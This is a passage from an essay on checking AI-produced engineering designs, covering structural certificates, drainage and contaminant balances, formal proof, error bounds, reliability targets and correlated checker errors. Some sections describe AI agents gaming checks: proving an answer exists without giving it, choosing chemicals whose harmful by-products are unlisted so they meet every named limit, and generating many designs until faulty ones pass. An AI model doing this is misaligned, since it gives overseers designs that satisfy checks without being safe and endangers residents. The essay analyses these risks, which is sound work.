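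Taking the worst value everywhere can be far too cautious. In one of Bleyer and Leclère's examples, a beam consists of 100 parallel fibres, and damage can take away 90% of a fibre's strength. If at most one fibre is damaged, the beam keeps about 98% of its capacity in the worst case. But using a single set of forces that must be safe wherever the damage occurs means treating every fibre as damaged, which proves only 10% of the capacity. Bleyer and Leclère instead let the forces adjust in proportion to the damage, and for this beam the adjusted forces gave the true worst case. The method can still be too pessimistic. When they allowed complete loss of fibres and also required the total force along the beam to be zero, it gave a capacity of zero as soon as more than one fibre could fail.

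When loads are uncertain, the forces in the structure must change with the load, because one set of forces generally cannot balance two different loads. The certificate therefore contains one set of forces for the expected load and another for each uncertain load. The checker confirms that each set balances its own load and that the worst combination of these forces stays within the structure's strength.

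Bleyer and Leclère tried this on a truss of 12 members with one main load and eight uncertain forces. Each uncertain force could act in either direction, up to a set percentage of the largest main load the truss could carry without them. When that limit was 6% or less, the truss could still carry its full main load. Above 6% its capacity fell, reaching zero at about 26%. They also checked all 256 combinations of extreme forces, and the worst matched the certificate's result exactly. For eight uncertain forces, the general method needs 17 strength conditions instead of the full list's 256. For 40, it would need 81 instead of about a trillion.

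This result covers far more than any set of trial loads could. But the truss members in the example have the same strength in tension and in compression, so the example leaves out buckling. Under the main load alone, the truss fails mainly because an upright directly beneath that load gives way in compression, which is where buckling would matter most. The load ranges are also assumptions. If the agent allows for sideways forces of 5% and the wind produces 20%, the certificate remains mathematically valid, but the truss has lost a good part of its capacity.

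### One storm at a time

Drains obey a mass balance too, which engineers call continuity. A checker can test it at each manhole and then compare the flow in each pipe with the pipe's capacity, which usually comes from Manning's formula:

Q = (1/n) × A × R^(2/3) × S^(1/2).

Q is the flow in cubic metres a second, and A is the area of the water's cross-section. R is A divided by the length of pipe wall the water touches in that cross-section, S is the slope, and n is a measure of roughness. Suppose the settlement's main pipe is concrete, 1.2 metres across, with a roughness of 0.013, and falls 5.5 metres over a kilometre. When it is full, A is 1.13 square metres and R is 0.3 metres, so the pipe can carry 2.9 cubic metres a second, which anyone can confirm with a pocket calculator.

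Small changes in the assumptions can use up the safety margin, as the table shows. Each row changes one thing about the original case.

| Condition | Pipe can carry (m³/s) | Pipe must carry (m³/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Original case, rain at 50 mm an hour | 2.9 | 1.9 |
| Rain at 90 mm an hour | 2.9 | 3.5 |
| Deposits 10 cm thick all round the wall | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| Water 3.5 m above the top of the pipe at the outlet | 1.7 | 1.9 |

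In the last row, the high water leaves only 2 metres of fall to drive the flow. This could happen in the settlement if the pond at the end of the pipe filled up, or twice a day in a coastal town when the tide came in.

Continuity holds in all four cases. If the heavy rain lasts ten minutes, about 370 cubic metres of water don't fit in the pipe. In the water balance, this excess is storage, even if it floods a basement.

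Drainage also lacks an equivalent of the lower-bound theorem, by which a ductile structure is safe if any set of internal forces balances the loads without exceeding the strength. Suppose a main pipe carrying 1.9 cubic metres a second divides into two branches that can each carry 1.2. A designer can assign 0.95 to each branch, which satisfies continuity and capacity. But if one branch starts lower, most of the water goes into it and backs up, and may come out through a basement drain before it is high enough to enter the other branch. The checker therefore has to run a hydraulic model to work out where the water will go.

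Many drains are trees with only one way down, so continuity alone determines their flows once the storm is known. If such a drain has no pumps or gates, and water never backs up from the outlet, more rain cannot produce less flow. The design can then be checked against a single severe storm, provided that storm is at least as heavy as every other storm being considered, in every place and at every minute. The settlement should use this shortcut where it can, but the check covers only storms up to the one chosen and doesn't cover blockages.

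A network of 30 pipes, each either open or blocked, has about a billion possible states. If no more than two pipes block at once, the number falls to 466. With ten storms and four water levels at the outlet, that makes 18,640 runs, which a computer could manage for a network of this size. Even if the design passes every run, the result applies only to the cases tested. These do not include half-blocked pipes, or a storm that starts over the far end of the basin and moves down the valley with the flow.

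### What a water balance leaves out

Mass balances are a good way to expose designs that cannot work. Suppose an agent's plan shows 10 kilograms of salt a day entering the treatment plant, 6 leaving in the waste and 2 going back to the taps. Two kilograms are missing, so either the plan is wrong or salt is building up inside the plant. A checker can find this discrepancy without knowing how the treatment works.

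A plan that passes this check can still poison people. Suppose the settlement uses 1,000 litres, recovers 980 and replaces the other 20 with clean water. The water balance closes, but it doesn't account for what is dissolved in the water, so the checker needs a separate balance for each contaminant.

Let c be the concentration of a contaminant in the used water. Treatment removes a fraction p, which leaves c(1 − p). The plant returns a fraction r of the water and clean water makes up the rest, so the concentration at the tap is rc(1 − p). Use then adds an amount Δc, and the next round of used water contains rc(1 − p) + Δc. The concentration stops changing when this equals c, which gives

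c = Δc / (1 − r(1 − p)).

At r = 0.98 and p = 0, the denominator is 0.02, so the concentration in the used water reaches 50 times the amount that each use adds. The concentration in the drinking water reaches 49 times that amount. If each use adds 10 milligrams per litre, the used water reaches 500 milligrams per litre.

The next table gives the final concentration in used water as a multiple of Δc.

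| Water recovered | Nothing removed | 5% removed per pass | 10% removed | 50% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 6.9 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 98% | 50 | 14.5 | 8.5 | 2.0 |
| 99% | 100 | 16.8 | 9.2 | 2.0 |

A plant that wastes less water builds up more of any contaminant it barely removes, because the wasted water was carrying the contaminant away. An agent told to save water would push the design in this direction unless somebody also gave it a limit for each contaminant. The top and bottom rows are nearly the same when treatment removes half, so the danger lies with substances that treatment barely removes. For those, small errors in measuring removal matter a great deal. At 98% recovery, raising removal from zero to 5% lowers the figure from 50 to 14.5, and a laboratory could easily miss 5%.

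In the formula, the final concentration always rises with Δc and r and falls with p. A checker who knows the highest plausible values of Δc and r, and the lowest plausible value of p, can therefore find the highest plausible concentration with one calculation. For a contaminant that behaves as the formula assumes, this is a better guarantee than the drains provide.

The formula makes two assumptions that may not hold in real treatment. The first is that lost water takes its share of the contaminant with it. If the water escapes as vapour and leaves a salt behind, and treatment removes none of the salt, the salt's concentration rises without limit. The second is that p stays the same at every concentration. Suppose treatment removes half of a contaminant, but never more than 8 milligrams per litre on one pass. A test at 10 milligrams per litre would correctly measure 50% removal. With 98%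 recovery and 10 milligrams per litre added on each pass, the formula then predicts a final level of about 20. Holding that level would require removing nearly 10 milligrams per litre on each pass, but the plant can remove only 8, so the concentration climbs to 108.

A short trial of the whole loop might not reveal the problem either. With 98% recovery and no removal, the contaminant takes 114 passes to reach 90% of its final level, which is almost a year if each pass takes three days. After a month it has reached only 18% of its final level, so a test that ended then would probably look like a success.

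The balance also covers only listed contaminants, and operators of real closed systems have found substances that nobody had listed. For the settlement's loop, a useful certificate would give a separate balance for each listed contaminant, with removal rates measured at the concentrations the design predicts and not just at those in fresh waste water. A checker could check the arithmetic in an afternoon, but the measurements would take months, and somebody would still have to sample the water for unlisted substances.

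## Formal proof and guaranteed error bounds

The certificates for the beam and the salt balance are short because each relies on a general result that people had already proved. Many engineering results depend on a long calculation alone, and somebody has to decide whether to believe it.

Mathematicians had to make that decision about the Kepler conjecture. In 1611 Johannes Kepler proposed that no arrangement of equal spheres fills space more densely than a grocer's stack of oranges, which fills about 74% of it. Thomas Hales, working with Samuel Ferguson, announced a proof in 1998. It included hundreds of pages of text and about three gigabytes of programs and data. The *Annals of Mathematics* gave it to a panel of 12 referees, whose head reported in 2003 that they were 99% certain the proof was right but could not certify all the computer calculations. The journal published it in 2005. In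 2010 Hales and five colleagues published a list of errors in the original proof, all of which they could repair.

By then Hales was well into a project to have a computer check every step. The project finished in 2014, and he and 21 co-authors described it in *A Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (2017). The referees had understood the method, but the calculation was too large for them to go through. The calculations for a large roof usually present the same problem.

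### How a proof assistant works

A proof assistant is a program that checks a proof line by line against fixed rules of logic. Lean and Rocq (formerly Coq) are two of the best known.

Suppose the settlement's recycling loop starts with clean water, each use adds 10 milligrams of salt per litre, and treatment removes half the salt on every pass. Someone claims that the used water never contains more than 20 milligrams per litre. The proof has four lines:

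1. After the first use the level is 10, which is not above 20.
2. If the level is at most 20 on some pass, treatment leaves at most 10.
3. The next use then brings it to at most 20.
4. A statement that is true at the start, and stays true from each pass to the next, is true on every pass.

A simulation of a thousand passes would support the claim for a thousand passes. The proof covers every pass, however long the loop runs.

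In a proof assistant, each line of a proof must be an assumption, a definition, or something that follows from earlier lines by a permitted rule. Authors usually write short commands such as "simplify" or "do the algebra", which the assistant expands into elementary steps. A small part of the program, called the kernel, then checks the expanded proof. If a buggy command or a language model produces an invalid step, the kernel rejects the proof, so nobody has to trust the author. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) notes that people can write a proof checker in a few hundred lines of code. The kernels of Lean and Rocq are longer, but still far shorter than the programs and proofs that people use them to check.

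People still have to trust the kernel, the computer it runs on, and above all the statement being proved. Lean cannot test the assumption that treatment removes half the salt.

### Untrusted search, trusted check

Proof assistants can also check certificates. Florath (2026), in *Formal Foundations and Proof-Carrying Certificates for q-ary Covering Codes in Lean 4*, applies this to a betting problem. Six football matches can each end in a win, a draw or a loss, which makes 729 possible sets of results. The problem is to find the fewest tickets that guarantee at least one with no more than one mistake. A 1989 paper listed 73 tickets that are enough. Florath copied the list into the proof assistant Lean, which confirmed that each of the 729 sets of results matches some ticket with at most one mistake.

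Even this kind of check takes Lean's kernel considerable computing resources for the largest lists. For eight matches, the list has 486 tickets and there are 6,561 outcomes. Florath therefore offers a faster mode that runs the check as compiled code, but its users must trust the compiled evaluator as well as the kernel. Engineers with a large roof model would probably face the same choice.

Proving that 72 tickets are too few would be a different task, because it would require ruling out every possible set of 72. The settlement can avoid the equivalent problem. Its residents need to know that the drains are big enough, but they don't need a proof that no cheaper drains would work.

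Hales's project used the same pattern on a much larger scale. Ordinary software solved tens of thousands of optimisation problems and supplied certificates, which the proof assistant checked. The certificates were based on duality, the principle behind the beam's two bounds.

### Calculations that people have proved

Chemical engineers have begun to write scientific programs in Lean, which is both a programming language and a proof assistant. In *Benchmarking Energy Calculations Using Formal Proofs*, Ugwuanyi, Jones and colleagues (2025) calculated the energy of interacting molecules. The formula contains a twelfth power, which a fast program computes by cubing a number and then squaring it twice. They proved that the fast version always equals the textbook one. A proof like this exposes a missing minus sign, an error that an ordinary programming language would run without a warning. Their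 results also matched benchmarks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

A later program from the same group is closer to water treatment. It uses measurements of how much gas a porous solid takes up to compute the solid's surface area, which matters for filter materials such as activated carbon. *LeanBET* (Ugwuanyi, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study in which 61 laboratories analysed the same measurements. For some materials the highest answer was more than five times the lowest, partly because analysts have to choose which stretch of the data to fit. An existing program, BETSI, removes that choice by trying every stretch and applying fixed rules. The Lean version comes with proofs that it tries every stretch, that each fit has the smallest possible error, and that the chosen fit obeys the rules. It agreed with BETSI to machine precision on 18 of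 19 data sets and differed by 0.03% on the other.

Both sets of proofs are about real numbers, which have unlimited digits, while the programs run on floating-point numbers, which keep about 16 digits. The proofs therefore do not reveal when one of two mathematically equal formulas builds up far more rounding error than the other. They also do not show that the theory suits the material, and the assumptions behind the surface-area formula hold only approximately for many real solids.

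Finite element analysis is much harder to formalise. A French group has worked towards it for years. In 2024 two of its members, Clément and Martin, published *Finite element method. Detailed proofs to be formalized in Coq*, 172 pages of unusually detailed pen-and-paper proofs written as preparation. Boldo, Clément and colleagues then formalised the material in about 45,000 lines of Rocq, described in *A Rocq Formalization of Simplicial Lagrange Finite Elements* (2025, revised April 2026). They know of no earlier formalisation of finite elements.

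The method approximates the unknown quantity within each piece of the structure by a polynomial, and their main theorem states that the values at the piece's nodes determine exactly one such polynomial. On a triangle, for example, three values at the corners determine one flat surface, and a gently curved surface needs three more at the midpoints of the sides. If two different surfaces could have the same node values, those values would not determine which one was the solution. Boldo and colleagues proved the theorem for triangles, tetrahedra and their equivalents in any number of dimensions, with polynomials of any degree.

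Nobody has yet proved in Rocq the step that joins the pieces into one system of equations, or a bound on the difference between the approximate and exact solutions. The group would then have to deal with rounding errors and show that a real C++ library does what the mathematics requires. Its elements record only values at nodes. Ordinary beam elements, which also record slopes, belong to another family. The group has proved one complete program correct, including its rounding errors, but that program solves the one-dimensional wave equation, which describes motion such as the vibration of a string.

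A formal proof of a roof design would need all of this, plus formal versions of the snow loads, buckling rules and joint behaviour. A proof of a drainage design would need the equations for pipes that fill, empty and back up, which none of these projects attempts. Somebody would also have to translate a design code's rules from prose into logic, and if they mistranslated one, the kernel would check the design against the wrong rule.

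The cost of expert labour has kept formal proof rare even in software, according to *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026). *AI Security Priorities* (2026) suggests that coding agents may make proofs practical for systems where they were previously too expensive. But the models that Yang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested early in the year for *Construction-Verification* still struggled with applied mathematics. When asked to find the lowest value of a function, they often proved that one existed without calculating it. An agent designing a drain could similarly prove that some pipe is wide enough without giving its diameter. Yang and colleagues prevented this by requiring the model to state its answer before proving that answer correct. Newer models may do better on the benchmark, but the same rule would be sensible for any design agent.

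### Bounding the error

Engineers don't have to prove a solver correct if they can put an upper limit on the error in its answer. An a posteriori ("after the fact") error bound is such a limit, calculated from the computed answer itself.

The loop described earlier recovers 98% of its water and removes none of a contaminant, and each use adds 10 milligrams per litre. A program simulates successive passes and stops when the level changes by no more than 1 milligram per litre. At 450 milligrams per litre, the next pass gives 0.98 × 450 + 10 = 451, so the program stops and reports 450.

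That looks settled, but a checker can find the error without rerunning the simulation. The exact level c satisfies c = 0.98c + 10. The reported level misses this equation by 1, and engineers call the mismatch the residual. Let e be the error, c − 450. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

e = 0.98e + 1,

so e = 1/0.02 = 50, and the true level is 500. The loop turns a residual of 1 into an error of 50.

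With thousands of equations, the same reasoning gives an upper limit on the error instead of its exact value. This limit is the residual multiplied by an amplification factor that depends on the system. The factor can be very large for a flexible roof, so the forces in a computed solution may balance almost perfectly while the displacements are badly wrong. Finding a guaranteed upper limit on the factor is usually the hard part.

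Finite element analysis adds another error because it replaces the exact shape of the solution with simple pieces. Clough could compare his plate with a theoretical value, but most structures have none. In 1947, William Prager and John Synge found a way to bound the error without one, for structures that deform in proportion to the load and spring back when it is removed. An engineer computes one solution whose movements fit together and another whose internal forces balance the loads. The difference between them, measured as energy, is at least as large as the error in either one. This bounds the error over the whole structure, but bounding the error in the stress at one point, such as the edge of a hole, takes further work. Analysis programs often report unguaranteed error estimates, which help engineers decide where to use smaller pieces but may be too low.

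Interval arithmetic handles rounding and inexact inputs by replacing each number with a lower and an upper limit. If "98% recovered" is a rounded figure, the true share lies between 97.5% and 98.5%, and the loop loses between 1.5% and 2.5% of its water on each pass. The final level of the contaminant is then between 10/0.025 and 10/0.015, or 400 and 667 milligrams per litre. The program always rounds the lower limit down and the upper limit up, so the exact answer cannot fall outside them. The same procedure works when the uncertainty is only in the sixteenth digit.

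Interval arithmetic can produce bounds too wide to be useful. If x lies between 4 and 5, it puts x − x between −1 and 1, because it treats the two x's as unrelated. Users can narrow the bounds by rearranging formulas or splitting a range into many small parts, which takes computing time. Hales's team used interval methods inside a proof assistant to prove hundreds of inequalities, which took about 5,000 processor-hours.

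For the settlement, error bounds are probably more useful than a solver proved correct, at least for now. Engineers could keep their current commercial program and require a bound with every result. They would still need validation to check that the equations describe the real system, because the bound only limits the difference between the computed and exact solutions of those equations.

### Guaranteed safe AI

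Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend this sort of guarantee to AI systems in general. They propose that a dangerous or safety-critical system should come with a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings; a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which shows that the system meets the specification according to the model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it does not. They allow the guarantee to cover an AI system's output instead of the system itself, so it can apply to designs. In the settlement, the world model would cover the storms, the pipes and the ground, the specification might allow a home to flood no more than once in 500 years, and the verifier would check the agent's drawings against both.

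"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" grades each component by the safety it would provide. For the verifier, ad hoc testing ranks near the bottom and formal proof ranks at the top. For the world model, a trained black box ranks low, a causal model fully audited by experts ranks higher, and a model proved consistent with the laws of physics ranks higher still.

Dalrymple and colleagues use bridges to support their case. By the figures they cite, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, compared with less than 0.4% per decade now, and they credit the improvement to a deeper theory of civil engineering. Better materials and inspection presumably helped too, but engineers achieved this without machine-checked proofs, so the example is a better argument for good theory than for formal proof.

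Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on the proposal since 2024 through a programme that runs until the end of 2027. Dalrymple, the programme's first director, explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he cancelled a plan to develop specialised AI because he expected general-purpose models to acquire most of the same abilities anyway. His successor, Ammann, wrote a new programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, in May 2026. It moves the £18 million set aside for the cancelled plan into tools for modelling and proof. She wants AI to do the hard work of finding certificates and a small trusted checker to check them, leaving people to examine the specifications and assumptions.

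The first applications are in cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading candidate in 2025 was a proved firewall for the internet connections of power grids and water systems. It might stop an intruder from changing the chemical dose in the settlement's loop, but it would not show that the dose was right. A more recent page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, announces £22 million for eight projects on whether AI can help prove production-grade software and hardware correct. These are reasonable places to start because programs follow written rules much more closely than soil or dirty water does, but they leave proofs of physical designs largely untried.

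### What the proof leaves out

The main objection to guaranteed safe AI is that a proof covers only the model and the specification, and the world may be too complicated to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues take this objection seriously and give several replies.

They argue that a model can include its own uncertainty, so that the guarantee becomes weaker where knowledge is poor. In their simplest example, the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, so a proof over n steps holds in the real world with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. The settlement's water goes round the loop about 122 times a year. If each trip counts as one step and ε is one in a thousand, the guarantee is about 89% for one year and 30% for ten. This is an honest way to report a proof, but someone still has to justify the value of ε, which is hardly possible for a contaminant that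 nobody has listed.

Another reply is that if an AI system could carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This may be a good argument about that danger, but it has little bearing on infrastructure, because an undersized drain can kill people even if the AI that designed it had a very poor model of the world.

The best defense of formal proof is that every safety method depends on assumptions about the world, and a formal model at least makes them explicit. An engineer who sizes a drainage pipe by hand also assumes a storm of a certain size, and a hydrologist can dispute that figure only if it is written down. People therefore have a good reason to ask an AI designer for an explicit model, but they still need a separate reason to believe the model is right.

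They also cannot rely on a model just because it has predicted well so far. In *Towards Safe World Models*, Yu (2026) reviews 163 works and concludes that predictive accuracy alone does not establish safety, because errors elsewhere, such as in observations or in the evaluation of plans, can also lead to unsafe decisions. In the settlement, a learned model of the treatment plant might predict well on ordinary days but poorly at the unusual settings that a design agent picks because they look cheap.

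The specification has a similar weakness. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a measure that tracks safety well in normal use may stop doing so once a system optimises for it. Suppose the specification limits 40 named contaminants, and the agent can choose among hundreds of treatment chemicals. A chemical whose harmful by-products are unlisted will look better than one whose by-products are listed, and the agent can prove that its choice meets every limit.

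Hales had no such difficulty with Kepler's spheres, which have only the properties that mathematicians give them. To check the formal statement of the theorem, a reader only has to compare it with Kepler's claim. Whether the settlement's water is safe to drink depends on facts that no definition contains. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect model of physics would not be enough to show whether a molecule is toxic to humans, because the answer also depends on facts about human cells that have to be learned by observation.

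## What testing and second checks can show about rare failures

People learn quickly from failures that happen often. But a roof that meets modern structural codes should almost never fall, so the people living under it learn very little about its safety from the fact that it hasn't fallen.

### How rarely a structure should fail

Structural codes set their safety targets as a reliability index, β. Suppose a column in the settlement's roof has an average strength of 1,000 kilonewtons, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 80. The heaviest load in a year averages 530, with a standard deviation of 60. The margin between strength and load then averages 470, with a standard deviation of √(80² + 60²), or 100. The average margin is 4.7 standard deviations above zero, so β is 4.7. If strength and load both follow the normal bell curve, the chance that the load exceeds the strength in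 any one year is about 1.3 in a million.

CEN's *EN 1990* (2002), the European standard that is the basis for the other structural Eurocodes, recommends a β of at least 4.7 for one year for ordinary buildings. Over 50 years the figure is 3.8, or about 7 failures in 100,000. *Target Reliability*, from an expert body called the Joint Committee on Structural Safety (JCSS), is less strict. It gives 4.2 for the most common case, which is about one failure in 100,000 a year, and keeps 4.7 for structures such as hospitals and main bridges where extra safety costs little. When the consequences of failure are extreme, as they probably are for a single roof over four thousand people, JCSS recommends a full cost-benefit analysis, which might show that nobody should build the structure at all.

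Real designs do not always reach these targets. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre assessed structural members designed to the Eurocodes in 20 countries and found that their reliability varied widely with national choices and sometimes fell below the target.

JCSS says that its targets also exclude failures due to human error or ignorance, so they cover only the risk that a competent design fails through chance, such as unusually heavy snow or weak steel. If an agent put the average yearly load at 530 kilonewtons when it was really 700, it would calculate a β of 4.7, but the true β would be 3. The chance of failure would then be about one in 740 a year, a thousand times the target.

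Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2026) guard against part of this problem in *Automating structural reliability analysis with a multi-agent large language model framework*. Their agents formulate each analysis and write the code, but a solver calculates every probability and a person confirms the main decisions. These safeguards don't help if the agents use the wrong load and the person accepts it.

### Three million years without a failure

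Let p be the chance that a structure fails in a given year. If the years are independent, the chance of n years without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which for small p is very close to e^(−pn). This chance falls to 5% when pn is 3.0, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is −3.0. After n years without a failure, we can therefore be 95% confident that p is no more than 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

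Supporting a claim of one failure in a million structure-years takes about three million structure-years without a failure. A single roof that stands for 50 years supports only the claim that its yearly chance of failure is below 6%. Ten thousand identical roofs would still take 300 years to provide enough evidence. They would also have to stand in different climates, because a mild winter in one valley puts little load on any of the roofs there, however many there are.

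Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, reached the same conclusion about flight software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a program that is allowed at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. By their calculation, testing one copy until its first failure would take more than a million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years.

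Fixing faults as they appear does not shorten the wait enough, because the frequent faults appear early and the rare ones remain. In one program that Butler and Finelli discuss, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first fix to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would need 23 fixes to reach the target, and the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years to appear.

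The argument is weaker for systems that face few events and can be tested quickly on a computer. By Butler and Finelli's figures, 16 days of testing could show that a program receiving one input a month meets the same target, if each test took a tenth of a second. They set such systems aside because they were writing about real-time control, but the settlement's drains are much like them. Suppose the basin has five storms a year and a hydraulic model simulates each in a second. To support a claim of one flood in 500 years, engineers need 1,500 simulated years without a flood, or 7,500 storms, which would take about two hours to simulate.

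Those two hours test the model of the drains. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) note in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests possible, and that more of the doubt now falls on the test set-up and the method for judging which answers are right. For the drains, it is uncertain whether the simulated storms resemble the basin's real ones and whether the real water goes where the model predicts.

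### Evidence from outside the test

The main reply to the arithmetic above is that engineers already know a lot before testing begins. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argue that someone who knows only that a system has run for a time T without failing should give it a T/(T + t) chance of running for a further time t. By this rule, after 50 years the roof would have only an even chance of lasting another 50. Almost nobody would think the odds were that low for an ordinary steel roof, because people also know about steel, the theory behind the design and thousands of similar roofs.

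Littlewood and Strigini agree that such knowledge can justify more confidence than testing alone. One reason is that engineers can test a structure under more stress than it is ever likely to meet. If the settlement's column holds under a test load of 900 kilonewtons, it can then fail only in a year when the load exceeds 900, which is more than six standard deviations above the average. The chance of that is less than one in a billion, so a test that takes one afternoon can justify more confidence than millions of years of watching the column in ordinary use.

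The result holds only if the column doesn't decay and the load estimates are right. If the average yearly load is really 700 kilonewtons, the same test guarantees only that the chance of failure is below one in 2,300. The result also depends on continuity, meaning that a column that survives a large load will survive a smaller one. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software usually lacks this property, because it fails on particular combinations of events rather than under too much of an identifiable stress. A water treatment plant has the property only in part. Engineers can test it with three times the expected salt, but not with a contaminant that nobody has identified.

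A designer's track record is weaker evidence than it looks. If a method has succeeded n times out of n, and the observer began with no opinion of it, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). An agent that has designed 20 roofs, all of them sound, would therefore have a 1 in 22 chance, or about 5%, of getting the next one wrong. Even this estimate assumes that the next roof resembles the others and that the agent has not changed. AI companies replace their models every few months, and a new version may make mistakes that the old one did not.

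For the same reason, small changes to trusted designs are easier to justify than new kinds of design. If an agent slightly alters a roof type with a long record, most of that record still applies, although strengthening one part can shift load onto another that was not designed to carry it. The unfamiliar roof of irregular members would have almost no record. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that combining good test results with a good record raises confidence, but not dramatically.

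Some engineers whom Littlewood and Strigini respect reject failure probabilities for design faults altogether, believing that such figures waste effort and encourage self-deception. Littlewood and Strigini reply that the uncertainty exists anyway, and that probabilities give people a way to argue about which practices reduce it. This seems right, provided people do not treat a figure that is mostly judgement as a measurement.

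Another option is to require less reliability from each system. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidelines that never allow anyone to assume safety software will fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needs a lower failure rate must have a separate protection system. In the settlement, a large reserve of stored water would similarly reduce the reliability anyone had to prove for the recycling loop.

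### When a second check misses the same mistake

In their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini suggest that much of the evidence from good practice supports the claim that a design has no faults at all. This idea is also useful for structures. Suppose 1% of designs contain a serious fault, and a faulty roof has a 1% chance of falling each year. Faults then add 1 in 10,000 to the average roof's yearly chance of falling, which is nearly 80 times the Eurocode target. A second check that catches most of these faults would reduce that chance far more than a little extra steel.

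If 1% of designs have a fault and an independent checker misses 10% of the faulty ones, 0.1% of all designs pass the check with a fault. If the checker shares the designer's errors and so misses 60%, 0.6% of all designs pass with a fault.

A shared error is a mistake that the designer and the checker both make for the same reason, so the check cannot reveal it. If 1% of designs are faulty, five-ninths of the faults come from shared errors, and the checker misses a tenth of the others, then the checker misses 60% of all faults and 0.6% of designs remain faulty. Adding a second checker with the same blind spot lowers that share only to 0.56%. If there were no shared errors and each checker independently missed a tenth of the faults, the first would leave 0.1% of designs faulty and the second would reduce that to 0.01%.

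A designer and a checker can fail on the same tasks even if they never communicate. Suppose nine design tasks out of ten are so easy that nobody gets them wrong, and on the tenth each person has a 10% chance of error. Both people are then wrong on 1% of the hard tasks, or one task in 1,000 overall. Each person is wrong on 1% of all tasks, so if their errors were independent, both would be wrong on only one task in 10,000. In general, if θ is the chance of error on a given task, the chance that two people both fail is the average of θ². This equals the square of the average θ plus the variance of θ, so any variation in difficulty makes joint failures more common than they would be if errors were independent.

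### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

In the 1980s, engineers hoped to make software safer by having separate teams write versions of the same program and choosing the output by majority vote. This method, N-version programming, works best if the versions fail independently. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson tested whether they do.

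Knight and Leveson gave one specification to 27 students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine. Each student wrote a program that read simulated radar echoes, tested 15 geometric conditions and decided whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students could not discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random acceptance tests, so that the tests would not filter out faults the programs shared. They then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared the answers with those of a heavily tested reference program.

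Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But in 1,255 cases two or more programs failed together, and in two of those cases eight did. If the programs had failed independently, only about 127 such cases would be expected, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

Some of the shared mistakes were ordinary gaps in understanding. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is zero or 180 degrees, and more than one student tested for only one of these angles. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not with rounded numbers. Every shared fault that Knight and Leveson found in their preliminary analysis appeared in programs from both universities. Even the program written by the most experienced real-time programmer shared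 several faults with others.

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and three of his former students disputed the result. They argued that the experiment was small, that the programmers worked without a rigorous development method, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that a proper process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs failed less often than those in the critics' experiments for which failure rates had been reported. They also said they had found no evidence that the critics had tested independence. Meanwhile, a NASA group had tested it with 20 programs from four universities, developed by a method close to the one the critics favoured. It also found that the programs did not fail independently.

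Knight and Leveson made the stronger case about independence, but they never claimed that second versions are useless. Their own figures show a large benefit. A single program failed on 0.07% of cases on average, while groups of three voting together failed on 0.004%.

A design check also has an advantage over their experiment, which counted a joint failure whenever two programs were wrong, even if the wrong answers differed. Unlike a missile system, a design office has weeks to sort out a disagreement. If two engineers size the settlement's main drain separately and get different wrong answers, the difference shows that something needs attention, so only matching errors pass unnoticed. This advantage disappears when the checker only answers "acceptable" or "not acceptable", because two wrong approvals look the same.

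In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI in place of the students. They used five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 programs passed the acceptance tests. Two or more programs failed together in 429 of a million cases, against about 115 expected. Shape of Code counted the joint failures within each language and found 426 for Pascal, 424 for Python and 424 for Rust. At least 416 of the cases must therefore have caused joint failures in all three languages, so changing the language did very little to make programs fail on different cases.

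Voting still helped. The average program failed 387 times, while the average group of three failed 131 times, and about two-thirds of all possible groups never failed. Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, but Knight and Leveson, who used the same specification, thought it did not cause the students' shared faults. Either way, a designer and a checker who work from the same brief can both misread it, which is a good reason to have someone else check the brief against the client's needs.

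### Searching for a design that passes

The figures so far assume a designer submits one design for checking. An AI agent can submit hundreds and keep those that pass, so the check's false passes (inadequate designs it accepts) matter much more.

Suppose 20% of an agent's candidates are adequate, and the check accepts all of these and 5% of the rest. Out of 100 candidates, it accepts 20 good designs and 4 bad ones, so about 17% of accepted designs are faulty. If only 1% of candidates are adequate, a check with the same error rates accepts 1 good design and about 5 bad ones, so about 83% of accepted designs are faulty.

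The settlement's agent could easily end up in the second position if the brief is hard to meet, say because it demands a very light roof. Of the 200 versions it produces overnight, 2 would be adequate, and about 10 faulty ones would also pass. The client would probably choose the cheapest of these 12. Leaving out something necessary is a common way to make a design cheap, so the chosen roof is more likely to be faulty than one picked at random from the 12, which would be faulty about 83% of the time.

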